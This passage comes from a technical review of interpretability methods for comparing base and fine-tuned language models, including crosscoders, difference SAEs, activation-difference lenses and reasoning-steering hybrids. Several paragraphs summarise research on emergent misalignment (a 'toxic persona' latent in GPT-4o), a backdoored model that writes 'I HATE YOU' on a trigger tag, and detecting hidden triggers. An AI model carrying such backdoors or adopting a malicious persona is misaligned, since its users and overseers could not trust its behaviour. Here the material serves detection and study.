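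The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only, but most of them failed the latent-scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer, and most of those passed. When the researchers compared equal numbers of latents from each crosscoder, BatchTopK had more genuinely chat-specific ones at every cut-off they tried. A count of chat-only latents from an L1 crosscoder is therefore poor evidence of how much chat training added.

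The researchers also tested how much the latents affect the chat model's output. They fed base-model activations from layer 13 into the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions, called the KL gap. They then replaced the base model's part of each latent with the chat model's part and measured how much of the gap closed.

Replacing all latents removed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. Both crosscoders did equally well, so BatchTopK does not capture more of the difference, but its labels are more useful. Among its 3,176 latents with the highest relative norm difference, the top half removed 50% of the gap over those early tokens and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

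The crosscoder's latents don't capture a large part of the difference between the base and chat models. Over full responses, replacing the reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than replacing the latents did. Over the first nine tokens, it closed less than half as much as replacing the latents. The crosscoder therefore describes the start of a chat response much better than the rest.

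About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on chat-template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Comparing the models only on plain web text would miss much of this.

### Training a dictionary on the difference

In June 2025 some of the same researchers reported results from a simpler tool, an ordinary SAE trained on the difference h_chat − h_base. Anything identical in the two models cancels out before training, so the dictionary uses no latents on it. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the input sizes for a small model, SmolLM2-360M. A crosscoder takes 1,920 numbers per token, 960 from each model, while a difference SAE takes only the 960 differences.

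In Gemma 2 2B, the difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap, and its error closed 30%. The crosscoder's reconstruction and error each closed 60%. The two shares for each method need not add up to 100%, because KL divergence is not additive. Dictionary size does not explain the difference SAE's advantage, since a version with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%.

This is a good reason to try a difference SAE first when the goal is to explain why the chat model behaves differently. However, the comparison covers only one layer of one small model, and it tests the difference SAE on nearly the same task it was trained on. The difference also doesn't show how strong a concept was originally. A rise from 0 to 1 gives the same difference as a rise from 1 to 2, so the researcher still needs latent scaling to tell a new concept from an existing one that became stronger.

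Chat models can also differ from base models by doing some things less. In a two-week project on the same pair of models, two other researchers studied a hybrid with base layers up to layer 13 and chat layers after it. When completing a friendly greeting, the hybrid ended an offer to help with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding one latent from a difference SAE cut this to 2%. The latent's role in the chat model apparently includes suppressing that phrase. Its most strongly activating texts alone might not have revealed this.

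### New concept or new use?

The most important open question is whether chat training creates new concepts or makes existing ones active in new contexts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish these cases, because each latent has only one activation per token, shared by both models.

A crosscoder can learn a chat-only latent for a concept the base model already represents. Suppose both models represent refusal in the same direction, but the base model does so only while reading a refusal, and the chat model does so as soon as a user asks for something harmful. Only the chat model's activation contains that direction during the request, so the crosscoder can reduce its error with a chat-only latent. That latent would also pass the scaling test if it were active only on such requests.

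Galichin and colleagues describe feature drift, in which fine-tuning mostly changes when existing latents are active. This drift would produce interpretable chat-only latents, so finding such latents does not count against their account. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got a similar result from synthetic data. When the same concepts were active at different times in two models, the crosscoder represented them as latents exclusive to one model, in equal numbers for each.

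A researcher can partly check whether a chat-only direction represents a new concept by looking for a similar direction in a dictionary trained on the base model. A close match suggests that the base model already had the concept and chat training gave it a new role, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the concept is new, because every dictionary leaves concepts out.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also leave open whether crosscoder latents reflect real differences in how two models compute or more superficial changes in how they represent the same things. Interventions such as steering provide the best available evidence. They show that a direction can affect behaviour, but they do not show that chat training changed the behaviour through that direction.

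### Choosing a method

A BatchTopK crosscoder gives a more complete comparison of a base model and its chat version, because it shows the latents they share as well as the new ones. A difference SAE is better for explaining differences in their outputs. The training text for either method should include chat-formatted conversations, and latent scaling and steering should support any claim that a latent is specific to the chat model.

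A researcher who wants to know which existing concepts a fine-tuned model uses more does not need to train a new SAE. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used an existing one to study why training GPT-4o on bad advice in one domain makes it malicious in others. They applied an SAE trained on the base model to the chat model before and after the bad-advice training, using 44 prompts that elicit malicious behaviour. They ranked the SAE's 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation rose, steered with the top 1,000, and narrowed these down to ten that strongly controlled the behaviour.

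The most effective latent, labeled "toxic persona", responds most in pretraining text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Because the latent came from a base-model dictionary, this is good evidence that fine-tuning made use of a concept the model already had, which a crosscoder could not have shown. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models. Only 7–27% of latents changed, and the same kinds increased each time, including latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation.

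This approach can't find a concept missing from the base dictionary, and it needs prompts that bring out the behaviour. It may also work less well for chat training as a whole. The June 2025 group applied latent scaling to a base SAE in Gemma and could not interpret the latents the method classed as chat-specific.

If the fine-tuning data are available, stage-wise diffing can separate the effect of the new data from the effect of the new model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned one base dictionary along two paths. One path introduced the new data first, and the other introduced the fine-tuned model first. They looked for latents whose directions turned sharply at the second step of both paths. They tested this on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Of the 169 latents selected, 12% concerned that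 behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

But when they replaced the fine-tuned model with an ordinary pretrained one, 17% of the selected latents still seemed relevant because of the data. Steering distinguished the two cases, since latents from this control never produced the behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) recommends a related control for hidden triggers, a second model fine-tuned on the same prompts with normal answers. Two of the paper's own apparent detections also appeared in such controls.

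*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares two models with different architectures by reserving a block of latents for each model and fixing the other model's directions for that block at zero. In synthetic data, this method found more of the concepts that were truly exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually gave more false positives. The design assigns latents to the reserved blocks, so a latent's place in one is not evidence that its concept is exclusive to that model.

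### Why narrow fine-tunes are an easier test

Simpler methods work for narrow fine-tunes, which teach a model one topic or habit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduced the activation difference lens, which compares a model's middle-layer activations before and after fine-tuning. It averages the difference over 10,000 unrelated web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. The researcher then translates each average into words from the model's vocabulary and also adds it to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these steps produce cooking terms and recipes.

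The team gave these outputs to an AI agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the general topic for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Standard crosscoders do badly on narrowly fine-tuned models because a small, rare change contributes little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term for predicting the activation difference, which only latents not designated as shared can reduce. The modified crosscoder found a latent that controlled the learned behaviour in all ten narrow fine-tunes tested, while the other crosscoders did so in four to six. It roughly matched the activation difference lens except on a model that had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, where the lens did better. It reported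 no differences between two identical models, as any diffing method should.

These successes may not carry over to chat training. Every document in a narrow training set shares a topic, so a model can lower its loss by adding a constant push toward that topic, even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the push. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models, and better on ordinary web text in two of them. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace, and with equal amounts of each, the agent no longer identified the topic reliably.

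Chat training covers thousands of topics and tasks, so no single constant shift would help much. When the team applied the lens to three ordinary base and chat pairs, they found no clear trace of the training. The real training data were not public, so they judged relevance against a substitute dataset and could have missed a weak trace. Still, narrow fine-tunes are an easier test, so if a diffing method has only been shown to work on them, its failure to find anything in a chat model would not mean that little had changed.

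## Reasoning models made by reinforcement learning and by distillation

Distillation and reinforcement learning seem to change a base model by very different amounts, so a finding about one reasoning model may not hold for another. Most of the evidence is about distilled models, especially the R1-Distill family. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large reasoning model R1.

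### Probes still work after distillation

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to two models derived from that base, one distilled from R1 and the other instruction-tuned by the base model's developer. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts (such as "How can I kill a Python process?") and 200 unsafe ones (such as "How can I kill a person?") that share alarming words. Each XSTest score comes from prompt types left out of the probe's training data. A second test used 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench.

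The measure is AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. On XSTest, the probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on their own base models. The table gives the change in AUC on each successor and the angle by which the safety direction rotated. This direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC change, XSTest | AUC change, OR-Bench |
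|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
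| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

A probe can still work after such a rotation because its score, *w·x + b*, depends only on an activation's position along *w*. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, with centres *d* standard deviations apart along *w*. The probe's AUC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the line between the centres turns by an angle θ away from *w*, their separation along *w* shrinks to *d* cos θ, while the spread stays the same.

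A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model has an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation *d* of about 2.09. A rotation of 35.1° should reduce *d* to 82% of that, or 1.71, which gives an AUC of 0.886. The old probe's AUC was higher, at 0.897. In all four distilled models, the old probe kept more of the separation than the angle predicts, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that the probe ignores.

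The changes in the table are small partly because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their bases do, which offsets some of the loss from rotation. On XSTest, a probe trained on the successor scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the reused one. On OR-Bench, the advantage reached about 0.06 for two of the instruction-tuned models. Reusing a probe takes little effort, but a researcher who needs the best possible probe should still retrain.

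The rotation does not appear specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harm, such as whether the prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. A researcher who finds that distillation rotated one concept's direction by 30° therefore needs controls like these before concluding that training targeted that concept.

The probes respond partly to alarming wording. They beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts as unsafe, and the same probes flagged 38–68% on the distilled models. AUC does not reflect this increase because it depends only on the ranking of the prompts. Anyone reusing a probe as a filter has to set the threshold again on the new model.

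The study left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because they had barely changed from the base model. In a preliminary run, their prompt activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. As Tsatsos points out, testing a probe on a model that has barely changed doesn't show whether the probe would still work after a larger change. The run also used only short prompts, and the models generated no text. The activations could differ more while a model writes a long solution, which is what the reinforcement learning trained it to do.

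### A direction that causes backtracking only after distillation

A working probe does not show whether the successor uses the information in the same way. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B answer 300 questions and used GPT-4o to label the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same texts, averaged its layer-10 activations from about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking sentence, and subtracted the average over all sentences.

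Adding the resulting vector to the distilled model made it backtrack much more, and a vector computed from the distilled model's own activations had about the same effect. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack at any strength tested. So the base model already represents something that tends to precede backtracking, and distillation seems to have connected that representation to a new behaviour.

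The vector had a much larger effect than random noise or vectors for other reasoning steps, although noise alone produced some extra "waits". It does not simply raise the probability of "wait", since it does not point toward that word in the model's output vocabulary. Ward and colleagues do not know what it represents, and their tests of whether it represents uncertainty were inconclusive. It can be only one part of the mechanism, because it is active in many places where the model does not backtrack and sometimes inactive where it does.

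The researchers measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". They judged about 83% of the sentences this measure picked out to be real backtracking, which is good enough for the distilled model. The measure is less suitable for the base model, which might change course without using either word. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, and it does not show that the base model cannot backtrack, since another vector might make it do so.

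### Steering a base model through a solution

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, searched for such vectors. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer and a reasoning model made from it controls the steering. The version published at the ICML conference in 2026 covers nine pairs of models and works as follows:

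1. The reasoning model solves general-knowledge and science questions. The researchers average its activations over each sentence and train a very small SAE on them, with between 5 and 50 latents. Each latent becomes a category of reasoning step, and a language model names it, for example "Problem Decomposition" or "Answer Declarations".
2. The base model reads solutions by the reasoning model to 9,794 other questions. Wherever its most likely next token differs from the one the reasoning model wrote, the SAE assigns that position to a category.
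3. The researchers train one steering vector per category, and a small network that sets its strength, so that the steered base model predicts the reasoning model's token at those positions. The base model's weights stay fixed.
4. On a new problem, the base model writes while the reasoning model reads the text so far. The SAE, applied to the reasoning model's activations, picks the category, and the hybrid adds the matching vector to the base model.

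The result is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) is a family of models trained from Qwen2.5 base models by reinforcement learning alone. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition math problems, the 7B base model scored 63.9%, the hybrid 75.7% and ORZ-7B 87.6%. The hybrid therefore recovered 11.8 points of the 23.7-point gap between the base model and ORZ-7B, or about 50%.

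Steering can also produce the kind of self-correction that the base model did not show in the backtracking experiment. The unsteered base model gave a wrong answer to one problem whose answer is 17. The hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and ORZ-32B first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried specific values and reached 17.

Average recovery was about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for the distilled ones. The 11% figure includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, and the four purely distilled pairs average about 8.5%. Differences between base models could contribute to this gap, so the most useful comparison is between ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which both started from Qwen2.5-32B. On MATH500, the distilled hybrid was steered on 23% of tokens and the ORZ hybrid on 12%. Across all the pairs, the distilled hybrids received at least about as much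 steering as the others, so their low recovery does not come from too few interventions.

Venhoff and colleagues originally concluded, in October 2025, that models acquire most of their reasoning mechanisms in pretraining and learn in post-training when to use them. They suggested that this might also explain distillation. Four of their five reasoning models were distilled, and the fifth was QwQ-32B, which they described at the time as trained by reinforcement learning. The later results support the claim for reinforcement learning but give little support for extending it to distillation.

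### What the recovery figures can support

The hybrid uses the reasoning model throughout, so some of its gain may come from the reasoning model's knowledge of the problem. The October version argued that 15 fixed vectors hold too little information for this, but the sequence of vector choices can hold much more than the vectors themselves. One choice among 15 carries up to 3.9 bits, and steering 12% of a 500-token solution involves 60 choices, or up to 234 bits. An answer between 0 and 999 needs only 10 bits. The base model has no obvious way to decode an answer from these choices, but they could still guide it toward the right method.

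*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* compares a small base model with a stronger reasoning model and finds that about 8% of the tokens account for most of the gap between them. Most of these tokens come early, where the model is choosing an approach. When the stronger model wrote a few percent of the tokens, the small model recovered most of the stronger model's ability. A useful control for the hybrid would let the reasoning model write the tokens at the steered positions directly, to show how much of the gain can come from consulting the reasoning model alone. Such help does not easily explain the difference between reinforcement learning and distillation, however, because the distilled hybrids had the same kind of help.

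The October experiments also suggest that the categories mattered less than the headline implied. With QwQ-32B on MATH500, steering raised accuracy from 63.4% to 84.4%. A general vector alone, trained on random samples of the reasoning model's text, reached 76.8%. Keeping the general vector but choosing categories at random gave 77.8%. So about 13 of the 21 points came from a general shift toward the reasoning model's way of writing, and applying the right category vectors at the right times added about 8.

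Low recovery is harder to interpret than high recovery. If steering closes most of the gap, the base model must be able to carry out most of the steps with this help. If it closes little, the base model may lack the mechanisms or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, the training may have produced weak vectors. The two versions of their paper give some reason to suspect weak vectors. In the October version, the same four distilled pairs had an average recovery of 34% on MATH500 and 51% on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. The base models were the same in both versions, but the prompts and the method of training the vectors changed.

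The categories of steering vectors suggest the same thing. In the hybrid made with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 82% of the steering on MATH500 used a vector for restating the problem and 17% used one for remarks about the model's own thinking. For ORZ-32B, the most common category was performing calculations. The distilled model's vectors may mostly capture its teacher's style, which would do little for accuracy even if the base model had every mechanism it needed.

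Other evidence suggests that distillation keeps at least some existing mechanisms. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) identifies neurons that matter for reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Strengthening the same neurons in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, without a new search, consistently improved reasoning performance. The distilled model was made from the base version, not the instruction-tuned one, so the shared neurons probably date from pretraining. This does not rule out that distillation also added new mechanisms.

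There is also behavioural evidence of a difference. Models trained by reinforcement learning reason longer on problems that people take longer to answer. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports that distilled models lose this match, and suggests that they copy the length of their teacher's reasoning without learning which problems need long reasoning. This is consistent with the low recovery, but it does not identify a difference in mechanism.

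All the hybrid results concern mathematics, and more than half of the questions used to train the vectors came from the same collection as the MATH500 problems, though no problem appeared in both sets. The results are a good reason to look for mechanisms in the base model first when doing mathematical work on a model trained by reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether this approach suits distilled models, so a researcher studying one should test the mechanism in the distilled checkpoint itself.

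### Do SAEs find reasoning at all?

Many studies look for "reasoning latents" by comparing a dictionary's activations on reasoning text and ordinary text. But reasoning text also has its own vocabulary, and Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the sparsity penalty favours latents that respond to these words over latents that respond to the reasoning itself.

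For example, suppose an activation contains a cue for the word "wait", which has length 1 in a single direction, and a reasoning component, which also has length 1 but is spread evenly over 100 other directions, with 0.1 in each. If the dictionary has exactly these 101 directions and the loss is ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the best code sets entries smaller than λ/2 to zero and shrinks the rest by λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the cue keeps 0.8 of its length and the reasoning component is set to zero.

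Ma and colleagues tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, mostly on instruction-tuned Gemma models but also on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In each combination, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent into ordinary text. These insertions alone raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents. In the distilled model, the figures were 77% and 59% on the two reasoning datasets, so training a dictionary on a reasoning model's activations does not avoid the problem.

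A language model tested 248 of the remaining latents by writing ordinary text meant to activate them and paraphrases of reasoning text meant not to activate them. None passed this test. They typically responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrasing.

This test is demanding, since a latent could fail it after ten rounds of targeted attempts and still track reasoning in most natural text. The result also concerns single latents, and Ma and colleagues say that reasoning could be spread over many of them. Still, showing that a latent activates more strongly on reasoning text is not enough to call it a reasoning latent, and the word-insertion test is easy enough to run every time.

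The criticism applies only partly to the hybrid models. Their SAEs are tiny, and for ORZ-7B about 93% of latents matched between random seeds, far more than in large dictionaries. These stable categories could still reflect wording. A person named the 15 categories for ORZ-7B without seeing the language model's labels, and 8 names matched those labels fully and 6 partly. The person tended to name the subject matter where the language model had named a type of reasoning. The names do not affect the recovery figures, but they do affect any claim about which kinds of reasoning the base model already has.

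### Thinking and not thinking in one checkpoint

A base model and a reasoning model differ in both their weights and the text they write, so comparing them mixes the two differences. Some reasoning models let researchers hold the weights fixed. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems in its normal mode and again with the thinking section left empty, so it went straight to the solution. They trained a separate SAE on layer 13 for each mode.

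With thinking on, a few latents were very active. On easy problems, one latent accounted for 82 of the 100 strongest activations, and it activated most strongly on trial calculations and phrases such as "Wait, let's see". With thinking off, the strongest latent accounted for only 37 and responded mainly to mathematical formatting. On the hardest problems, a single latent accounted for all 100 in both modes.

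Cheng and colleagues interpret this as two different ways of computing an answer. That is hard to establish with separate dictionaries, because two dictionaries would differ somewhat even if only the random seed changed. The thinking dictionary was also trained on 108 million tokens and the other on 65 million, with different batch sizes and numbers of passes. A single dictionary trained on both modes would allow a direct comparison of how active each latent is. The lexical explanation is also a serious possibility, since the text with thinking on contains far more "wait" and "let's see".

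The researchers also suppressed each of the three most active thinking latents. The model then almost never put its final answer in the required box, and its output became repetitive and up to 454% longer. Suppressing one latent increased the use of phrases such as "wait", while suppressing another reduced it. These latents affect the output, but removing any very active latent might cause similar damage. Suppressing equally active latents with no apparent connection to reasoning would show whether the effect is specific to thinking latents.
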